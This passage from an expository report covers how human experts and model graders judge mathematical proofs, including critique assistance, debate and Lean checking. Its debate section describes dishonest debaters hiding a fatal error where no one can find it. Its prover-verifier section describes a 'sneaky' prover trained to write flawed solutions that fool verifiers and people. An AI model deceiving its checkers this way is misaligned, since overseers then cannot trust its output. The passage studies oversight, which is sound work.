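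The share of easy items also affects the agreement rate. For *CrowdMath* (2026), a collection of online discussions about mathematical research, two experts checked 298 posts for such things as a proof, a question or an error. They agreed on 294 posts, or 98.7%, but neither expert found any of these things in 278 of the posts. On the 20 posts where at least one expert did, they agreed on 16, or 80%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 for all the posts and 0.79 for those 20, so the correction removed only part of the difference.

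### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are due to carelessness. When the teaching assistants graded an answer differently, it was often because one of them had missed an error. In *CrowdMath*, two of the four disagreements may have arisen because someone's numbering was off by one post. Such a disagreement usually ends when one expert shows the other the overlooked line, and the corrected label is as good as any other.

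Other disagreements come from an ambiguous rubric. The matroid referees agreed about what was missing and how hard it would be to supply, but were unsure which verdict that called for. The model in the study by Mahinpei and colleagues often found a real mistake and then graded it more harshly than the assistants did, probably because the rubric left graders to decide whether an error was major or minor. It also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip. To settle disagreements like these, the organisers have to clarify the rule and reapply it to every item it affects, rather than just reread the proof.

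The form that experts fill in can help separate the two causes. Nie and colleagues have a model judge first whether a proposed error is real, and then whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. Human markers can answer the same questions. If they disagree about whether the error is real, at least one of them has probably misread something, but if they disagree only about its seriousness, the standard needs attention. *ComBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a human audit of 50 automatic proof grades. The auditors accepted 45, classed 4 as debatable cases near a rubric boundary, and rejected 1 as clearly wrong. The acceptance rate is therefore 90% or 98%, depending on whether the debatable grades count as accepted.

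Experts can also read carefully, understand the instructions and still differ over what needs proof. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted the argument did not change their minds when shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

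Given that response, carelessness probably does not explain most of the disagreement, since a reader who had overlooked a gap should change their verdict on seeing it. These mathematicians apparently saw the gap and did not think it mattered. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, so an adjudicator who sides with the more confident expert would tend to produce stricter labels.

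Inglis and colleagues concluded from an experiment with only one argument that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement when they showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The participants disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. They regarded the two disputed arguments as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. Real differences over standards therefore seem to be concentrated in certain kinds of argument, which organisers can look out for during the pilot. Experts can then follow a written standard on which convention to apply, though they may still disagree about whether it is the right one.

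### Publishing the disagreement and keeping disputed items

A published set of labels should include each expert's original verdict, the final label and the reason for any change. Without the original verdicts, nobody can tell whether a grader that disagrees with the final label has blundered or sided with one of the experts. Users also need kappa alongside plain agreement. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a grader could reach 78.4% agreement with a kappa of 0 on Ma and colleagues' collection by rejecting every proof.

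Dropping the items on which experts disagreed makes the labels cleaner, because it removes many mistakes and cases with no settled answer, but it also removes difficult proofs. In the earlier example of 100 flawed proofs, both experts caught the flaw in 64 and only one caught it in 32. Suppose a grader passes 4 of the 64 and 20 of the 32. If a team drops the disputed proofs, the grader's false acceptance rate is about 6%. If the team settles the disputes and keeps those proofs, the rate is 24 out of 96, or 25%.

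The 6% figure is correct for proofs whose flaws every expert notices. Users can't restrict the grader to such proofs, because nobody knows in advance which new proofs experts would dispute. A benchmark made only from the First Proof solutions that experts graded unanimously would leave out the matroid solution, which is a particularly useful test because it has false citations and omits a plausible step.

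Forcing a label on every disputed item causes a different problem, because a grader can lose marks for giving a verdict that qualified mathematicians share. The cause of each dispute suggests how to handle it. If one expert missed an error, correcting that expert's verdict gives the item a firm label, and it belongs in the main set. If the rubric was unclear, the item can return after the organisers clarify the rubric and the experts mark the proof again. If the experts still differ over what needs proof, the item should keep both verdicts, and the grader's results on such items should appear separately.

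*RMA* (2026), which describes a system for research mathematics, reports its experts' verdicts on solutions to First Proof's first batch in a similar way. It labels a solution correct or incorrect only if every assigned expert gave that verdict. It reports the rest as "inconclusive", so readers can see how many solutions the experts did not agree on.

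## Helping people judge longer arguments

Reliable labels require at least two expert readings of every argument, and one reading of a long argument can take most of a working day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce how much the expert has to read. A model can list suspected flaws for the expert to check, or two models can debate until they narrow their disagreement to a single step. In mathematics, a program can check a translation of the proof into a formal language, and the expert then examines what the translation claims to prove.

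### Checking flaws that a model reports

A *critique* is a written comment that points out a specific fault. A reviewer who receives critiques only has to decide whether each one is correct, which usually takes less work than finding the fault without help.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in short summaries. Each summary answered a question about a passage, such as what its setting was. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game. Labellers who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked alone. People also wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a particular flaw in mind, and assisted labellers found the intended flaw 50%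 more often.

The same experiments suggested that large models may detect flaws they do not describe. This limits their use as assistants, because a reviewer who learns only that something is wrong still has to find the flaw.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly on code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs difficult, the team asked contractors to confirm that an existing model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

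Contractors then compared critiques without knowing their source. On code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues, who did not claim that these were the best reviewers available, attributed the gap mainly to how short the human reviews were, and also to reviewers lacking specialist knowledge and some bugs being hard to find.

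CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques covered more real problems but contained more invented ones and more quibbles. When contractors edited the model's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. They mostly filtered the model's comments, often deleting some and less often adding their own.

Filtering a critic's list of reported flaws can show that a chain is unsound, because one confirmed fatal flaw is enough, but it can't show that the chain is sound. Suppose a critic reports four flaws in a fifty-step proof and an expert takes 15 minutes to refute each one. The expert has spent one hour instead of the five that a full reading would take under the earlier assumptions, but has only established that those four objections fail. The proof may still contain a flaw that the critic missed. To pass the proof, the expert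 has to read the rest or know how often the critic misses flaws in proofs of that kind.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither tested proofs. A reviewer can often confirm a bug by running the program, but confirming an objection to a proof may require rereading everything the disputed step depends on. The percentages therefore support the method in general but are little evidence of how well a current critic would help a referee.

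### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

In a debate, one model defends a conclusion and another attacks it. The defender splits the conclusion into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the defender then splits that claim. They stop when the disputed claim is small enough for a human to judge. If every claim splits into ten, three rounds narrow a thousand-step argument to one step, and the judge does not have to read the other 999.

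This works only if the opponent can tell which claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution at the time.

Prime numbers provide an example, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, credit to Barnes. Here is a small version. A debater claims that 91 is prime. If it were, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation does not reveal what divides it. The debater now offers an argument in four parts:

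1. Neither 2 nor 3 divides 91.
2. Neither 4 nor 5 divides 91.
3. Neither 6 nor 7 divides 91.
4. Neither 8 nor 9 divides 91.

If all four were true, 91 would be prime, because any composite number below 100 has a divisor from 2 to 9. But 91 = 7 × 13, so one of them must be false, and with a number this small anyone can find which one.

A computer can still do the remainder test quickly on a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes of similar size, but no known method would find a factor on today's computers in a reasonable time. If the debater divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains none, both sides can know that one claim is false, but neither can say which.

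An opponent who picks a range at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false claim. If the judge accepts the argument whenever the disputed claim holds up, the debater almost always wins despite the false claim. If the judge rejects the argument whenever the opponent says there is an error somewhere, the judge will also reject sound arguments, because an opponent can say the same about them. With prime numbers, the opponent could show the judge the remainder test, but other arguments may have no such short refutation.

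In ordinary reasoning, the faulty step is harder to find because steps depend on one another. Each step of a long estimate may look acceptable given the earlier figures it uses, even though the final result is plainly impossible. Referees face a milder form of this problem when they know a counterexample to a theorem. They can reject any proof of it at once, but finding the faulty step may take much longer.

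Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the opponent into an *estimator*, which gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to name the false one. If one claim among a thousand is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each claim 99.9%. The defender, now called the *prover*, must pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If the prover can't distinguish the false claim from the true ones either, it can't show that 99.9% is wrong for any of them. The estimator can therefore express justified doubt about the conclusion without locating the error. The paper's proof relies on *computational indistinguishability*, which here means that no feasible calculation can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth.

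The same small doubts could also defeat a sound argument. An estimate of 99.9% for a true claim is nearly right, so the prover gains little by challenging it. But a thousand such estimates together imply one expected error. The guarantee therefore assumes *stability*, meaning that the prover can argue for a true conclusion in a way that small errors in the probabilities do not overturn. A proof with a thousand indispensable steps does not obviously meet that condition.

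The protocol also assumes that the two debaters have comparable computing power and that the human judges the smallest claims correctly. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters. It does not establish whether real models would learn to play this way or whether people would judge their debates well.

### Letting a program check the inferences

A *formal proof* is written in a language so precise that a program can check every inference. Lean is a widely used language of this kind. Its users can skip part of a proof with the keyword "sorry" or add their own axioms, so a reader should first confirm that the proof contains neither. If Lean then accepts it, the theorem follows from the standard axioms, however long the proof is.

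The human still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that *a* is at least as large as *b* and writes this as "*a* − *b* is not negative". For natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof immediately, even if *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. Every inference is valid, but the theorem is not the intended one. Definitions need the same care, because an error in one changes the meaning of every statement that uses it.

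Checking statements can still save a lot of reading. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog article by noze, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science in August 2026, in 249 pages with a Lean proof for each. A reader who trusts Lean can check the formal statements of these results instead of reading all the pages. Checking them may take a specialist, but the amount of work no longer depends on the length of the proofs.

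This saving applies when someone wants to know whether the theorem is true. Checking whether the written argument is sound is a different problem, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows with a school-level example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In their deliberately faulty proof, they factorise the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and say that both factors are non-negative. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². At x = 0, the faulty factorisation gives −1, while the original expression equals 1.

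Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true, so the Lean proof established the conclusion, but the written argument was still wrong. As a test of the written argument, the Lean check only checked the final answer, so it had the same weakness as in the tank example.

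If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, it rewards a model for making such repairs. The model can revise the translation until it compiles, and the test doesn't reward it for keeping the original reasoning.

The same thing has happened in research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a written proof with a Lean version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of the written proof with the Lean version and found differences.

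One lemma in the written proof controls a function and its first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem reaches a similar conclusion but needs *m* + 5 derivatives. Because it assumes more, it does not establish the written lemma. In a later estimate involving pressure, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound. Neither discrepancy shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

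Their comparison is also a recent example of critique assistance. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it reported the discrepancy in just over three minutes and pointed to the relevant lines. The researchers call their own checking of both versions delicate and highly time-consuming. The model's reports were specific enough for people to verify, but doing so still took expertise in both Lean and the mathematics.

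Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the written proof are reading an argument that no program has checked.

A clear statement of how closely the formal proof matches the written one would help readers decide how much to check. For example, the supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a November paper on a related equation, explains that Lean has verified both parts of the theorem, but that the formal proof follows the written one at some steps and differs at others.

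### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

If each family has one main result, about 156 results came with a Lean proof and 216 without. In the trial by Abouzaid and colleagues, each solution took roughly 12 hours of expert time. At that rate, refereeing the 216 would take nearly 2,600 hours. That doesn't include checking the formal statements of the other 156 or comparing their written proofs with the Lean versions.

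The first withdrawals came the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while other coverage credits experts.

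The sign error shows how one paper can rely on a mistake in another. A referee who received only one of the two dependent papers might have found nothing wrong with its steps, because the mistake was in a result cited from elsewhere. In a large collection by one author, human or machine, referees also need to check such references.

Outside mathematicians have read only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. He expected the community to need time to accept the results.

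In late November, Infobae still put the formalised share at about 42%. Its article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports the view of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that Lean had not verified.

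None of this gives an error rate. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only errors that someone has found and that OpenAI considered fatal. Fully refereeing a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts would give a much better estimate than the impressions of people who chose which ones to read.

### Training models to write readable arguments

Poor writing slows down every kind of human checking. Roland Bauerschmidt, a New York University mathematician quoted by Infobae, dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI rubbish, although another mathematician thought the ones he had seen were better at citing earlier work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected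 it outright as a journal editor.

The same article describes an attempt to get help from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which labeled at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination" and recommended against using it without a complete expert audit. Even if that warning was right, it left experts to audit the whole proof, which is the work a useful critique should reduce.

A correct proof can also be hard to understand. The October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). He was not sure anyone understood the proof, which nobody had yet verified. A Lean proof would settle whether the theorem holds, but mathematicians would still need a readable argument to learn why it holds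 or to use its method elsewhere.

People can rewrite a model's proof, as they did for one of the October results, but that takes expert time as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to write more clearly. They worked with school-level mathematics and used *legibility* to mean reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Their method trains a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that fool it. Training then repeats, which exposes the verifier to new attempts to deceive it.

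The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also had people check the solutions in limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, which suggests that arguments a small model can follow are also easier for people to check quickly.

People judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately as training went on. The method can make sound arguments easier to recognise or flawed ones harder to catch, depending on what the prover is rewarded for. A reader who receives a clear, confident proof from an unknown model can't tell from its style which kind of training produced it. Using the method on research proofs would also require a verifier that can tell sound arguments from flawed ones at that level. A small model that checks school mathematics is little evidence that such a verifier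 exists.

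## Choices in setting up a model grader

Most people who want a model grader use an existing language model instead of training their own. They still have to decide what it should return, what to show it besides the argument, how to instruct it, how long to let it reason, and what to do when repeated runs disagree. In some tests, these choices changed the results more than switching to a stronger model did.

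### What the grader returns

Besides verdicts and scores, a grader can return the position of the first error. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders on the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*, 42 of which were sound. Each grader labelled every step, and a solution passed only if all its steps did. In a separate task, the grader had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. These are the results for six of the graders, all released in 2025 or earlier:

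| Grader | Balanced accuracy, whole solutions | Balanced accuracy, first error | False acceptance, steps | False rejection, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 70.6% | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 83.9% | 64.0% | 38.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 78.2% | 53.5% | 56.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 58.9% | 52.4% | 85.9% | 1.8% |
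| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 57.0% | 49.4% | 89.9% | 1.6% |

The weak graders passed nearly every step, right or wrong. Llama scored 49.4% on finding the first error almost entirely by answering "no error", which is correct for the sound solutions. It found the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. Pandit and colleagues noticed that the ranking of graders roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, so a grader may need some of that ability. In one solution, a model claimed that two polynomials were identical but proved only that they were equal at a single point. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranking grader from ByteDance, passed the step.

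Judging a whole solution is easier than finding its first error because the flawed solutions had nearly five wrong steps on average, and a grader needs to flag only one of them. It can even reject a flawed solution by objecting to a correct step. In the published figures, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, going by its step labels, but its first objection fell on the first wrong step in only 107. In the other 41, it either overlooked the first error and flagged a later step or objected to an earlier, correct step. This hardly matters to someone filtering out bad solutions, but an author who wants to repair the proof would start in the wrong place.

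For the strong graders, having the model label every step and taking the first error from those labels worked better than asking for the first error directly. GPT-5's balanced accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5% to 66.1%. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labeling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely. Some weaker graders did worse this way, so both methods are worth testing.

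The same team had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. On most problems, each model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that a grader may not need to be as powerful as the model it grades. The solving rate is easy to beat, though, because a grader that passes every step already matches it, and one that catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones exceeds it. Claude Sonnet 4 did so even though it passed more than half of the wrong steps in the full test.

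Scores are useful for ranking solutions. Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. When o3 gave only correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the chosen proofs averaged 2.48 out of 7 on the experts' marks. When it gave scores from 0 to 7, they averaged 4.14. Choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. The scoring grader was the team's best set-up and also used a reference solution, a marking scheme and five runs, so the scale probably accounts for only part of the gain.

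Model graders are less reliable when they assign scores in the middle of a scale than when they judge whether a solution is complete. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem and a solution and asked for a score from 0 to 7. On solutions to 2025 olympiad problems, the model's scores differed from the experts' by 2.32 points on average, and it almost never gave a score below 3. The experts' scores differed from their average by only 1.87 points, so giving every solution that average score would have been more accurate than using the model. The model still distinguished complete solutions from incomplete ones well.

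### Process reward models and critics

A *process reward model* is trained to give each step a numerical score, without an explanation. The user chooses the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. A *critic* is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the steps before giving a verdict. All the graders in the table are critics.

According to Pandit and colleagues, process reward models score whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is correct. By that measure, striking out the 6 in the 64-litre tank example is a good step. Scoring steps this way also requires a short answer to check, which a proof usually doesn't have. The criticism applies less to models trained on human step labels, such as the 800,000 that Lightman and colleagues collected, but those labels are expensive.

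A critic can supply the labels instead. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a Qwen model from Alibaba grades each step of a smaller model's solutions without seeing the correct answer, and its judgments become training data for a process reward model. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but the trained model is likely to learn the critic's mistakes.

Process reward models did poorly on *Hard2Verify*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older and mostly easier test, but it scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. This score is the *balanced F1*, the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on sound and on flawed items, which is low if either accuracy is low. The model passed 78% of the wrong steps but also rejected 44% of the sound solutions, since one low step score is enough to fail a solution. Judging from the percentages, this model was probably tested on only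 18 sound solutions, so the 44% is rough.

Critics also have practical advantages. A user can describe the grading standard to them and let them reason for longer. An expert can check a critic's written objection, but not a bare score such as 0.31.

### What the grader is shown

Ma and colleagues measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help a grader, using expert-marked solutions to competition problems. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score, in points on the 0–7 scale:

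| Model | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. Without either document, o3 gave weak proofs (those marked 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too many, and gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with both documents. Ma and colleagues conclude that a grader without this help struggles to judge how much progress an incomplete proof makes.

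The experts had used the same marking schemes, so the improvement looks larger than it would with an independently written scheme. o3 agreed less with the experts when the team gave it a newly generated scheme. The experts' scheme therefore gives the grader information about how they distribute marks, besides helping it understand the problem. A rubric written after the experts have finished marking will probably bring a smaller gain. The rubric also sets how rigorous a proof must be, as the two rubrics in *QEDBENCH* do.

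A marking scheme can also mislead the grader. When the best grader's scores differed widely from the experts', it had sometimes rewarded solutions that followed the scheme's structure but relied on false central claims. In other cases it had deducted marks twice for one flaw or required justification for trivial details.

Mahdavi and colleagues had the model write its own rubric from reference solutions. The model groups the reference solutions by approach and picks the group closest to the solution it is grading. It then identifies the main ideas in that approach, divides seven points among them, and marks the solution. Most of this work doesn't depend on the solution being graded, so the user can do it once per problem and reuse the results.

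| What the grader used | Average error, 2025 olympiads | Average error, older olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Plus a similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Plus a rubric derived from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Plus a rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

In the last version, the rubric gives points for proving particular intermediate results, or equivalent ones. Here too, a reference solution helped much less on its own than with a rubric. It matters that the reference takes a similar approach to the proof being graded, because the grader treats a contradiction with the reference as an error, and a valid proof that takes a different approach might seem to contradict it.

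Nearly all of this improvement was in assigning partial credit. Even the simplest set-up was enough to separate complete solutions from incomplete ones, so a user who only needs to know whether an olympiad proof is sound may gain less from a rubric than these averages suggest.

### How the grader is instructed

A *prompt* is the text used to instruct the model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave six models three different prompts for judging competition proofs. One prompt contained few instructions, one required a strict check of each step, and one described a scoring rubric. The models received no reference solutions.

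The strict prompt reduced the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, by 27.3 points. Averaged over all prompts, the weakest and strongest models in the study differed by only about 11 points (76.6% against 87.7%). Under the strict prompt, the models rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader that reads step by step may miss how the overall structure of a proof resolves an apparent local problem. But Pandit and colleagues got good results from step-by-step labels, so the demand for strictness may have lowered accuracy more than the step-by-step reading did.

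Instructions made less difference in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. With the marking scheme and reference solution held constant, o3's grades were closest to the experts' when it could give credit for valid alternative approaches, with an average error of 0.96 points compared with 1.10 under strict instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better under strict instructions, with an average error of 1.23 points compared with 1.34. The wording of the prompt may have mattered so little because a marking scheme already specifies how strict to be.

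Naik and colleagues also examined why smaller models accept flawed proofs and found two common failures. In the first, the grader repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. For example, a proof might claim that if *a* > *b* and *c* > *d*, then *a* − *c* > *b* − *d*. This is false, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 but 5 − 3 < 4 − 1, yet a grader can restate the claim and accept it. In the researchers' example, gpt-oss-120B accepted a similarly invalid combination of inequalities.

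In the second failure, the grader silently repairs the proof. Suppose a proof that *n*² + *n* is always even covers only even *n*. The grader fills in the odd case itself, using the fact that *n* + 1 is then even, and passes the incomplete proof because the claim is true. A more capable grader is better at filling such gaps, so this failure may not disappear as models improve.

Prompts aimed at these failures can help. One asks the model to identify the premises of each step and check that the conclusion follows from them. Another asks it to try to repair the proof and reject it if any repair is needed, which uses the model's habit of fixing gaps to expose them. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to search for such prompts and settled on twelve. Using all twelve, gpt-oss-120B found nearly all of the 140 errors in a development set. With the strictest prompt alone,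 it found 108. Another model wrote the descriptions of these errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of the descriptions.

Several of these prompts reject too many sound proofs to work alone. A single long prompt that merged the prompts of the team's final grader performed only about as well as an ordinary prompt. The benefit came from running the checks separately and combining the verdicts.

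### How long the grader reasons

Many current models can vary how much computation they use for reasoning before they answer, and some have a setting for it. Pandit and colleagues raised this setting from low to high for three graders. On step labels, balanced F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% relative to its score at the low setting.

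They also tried giving gpt-oss-20B more computation by running it between 4 and 16 times at low effort and taking the majority verdict on each step. This did hardly better than a single low-effort run and far worse than one high-effort run. Their explanation is that a grader has to work through the steps in order, so several low-effort runs can't replace a careful one.

Longer reasoning also makes verdicts more repeatable. Naik and colleagues had each model grade the same proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. This rate rose with reasoning effort for every model. Repeatability is useful, but a grader can repeat the same mistake.

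### Combining repeated runs

In *threshold voting*, a chain passes if at least *t* out of *n* runs accept it. Let *p* be the false acceptance rate of one run and *q* its false rejection rate. If the errors of the runs are independent, the combined rates are:

False acceptance = sum over *j* from *t* to *n* of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

False rejection = sum over *j* from 0 to *t* − 1 of C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − *q*)ʲ × *q*ⁿ⁻ʲ

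Here *j* is the number of runs that accept the chain, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* runs out of *n*. *Pessimistic aggregation* sets *t* equal to *n*, so one rejection is enough to fail the chain. The formulas then become:

False acceptance = *p*ⁿ

False rejection = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table applies them to a grader that wrongly rejects 5% of sound chains in a single run, with two possible values for the share of flawed chains it accepts:

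| Rule | False acceptance, *p* = 40% | False acceptance, *p* = 60% | False rejection, *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| At least 3 of 5 accept | 31.7% | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| At least 8 of 12 accept | 5.7% | 43.8% | under 0.1% |
| All 5 accept | 1.0% | 7.8% | 22.6% |
| All 12 accept | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 46.0% |

If a single run misses most flaws, a majority vote makes the grader worse, because the runs that find the flaw are usually outvoted. This may also explain the disappointing results of voting with gpt-oss-20B. If at low effort it passed about as many correct steps as at high effort, its balanced F1 of 59.7 means it missed more than half of the wrong steps.

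*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules directly. On olympiad proofs, adding runs barely changed the results of majority voting but steadily improved those of pessimistic aggregation. With GPT-5-mini, using computation for several pessimistic runs also improved results more than using it for longer reasoning. Repeated grading can therefore help, as long as the rule doesn't discard an error that only one run found.

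The stricter rule produced more false rejections, as the formula predicts. To see whether these really were mistakes, Huang and colleagues read a sample of proofs that the experts had passed and the grader had rejected:

| Grader | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Groundless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
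| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

By this count, many of the strong graders' supposed false rejections were errors in the expert labels, so the measured increase in false rejections from pessimistic aggregation was too large for these graders. For the small Qwen model, the increase was real. The reviewers had developed the method and the samples were small, so other experts should repeat the check before anyone uses these proportions to correct a published rate.

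*AdvancedMathBench* combines training with pessimistic aggregation. Training rewarded its grader, a 35-billion-parameter model, both for correct verdicts and for analyses that agreed with the experts' assessments. The grader reads each proof eight times and passes it only if every reading finds it correct. On a held-out set, it outperformed GPT-5.5 running at its highest reasoning setting.

Naik and colleagues chose a less strict rule. Their final grader makes twelve calls with eight prompts and passes a proof if at least eight calls accept it. Five calls use the same general prompt, and the other seven each have a special purpose, such as checking the conditions of every theorem or looking for missing cases. This raised the balanced accuracy of small models by up to 9.1 points and the rate at which repeated verdicts agreed by up to 15.9 points. They tuned the prompts and the threshold on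 gpt-oss-120B with one collection of proofs, but the grader also improved results with other models and on two other collections.

The small models came close to the large ones in balanced accuracy but made different errors. On the collection used for tuning, gpt-oss-120B with the twelve calls accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones. GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5% of flawed proofs with a single call.

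### Errors that all runs share

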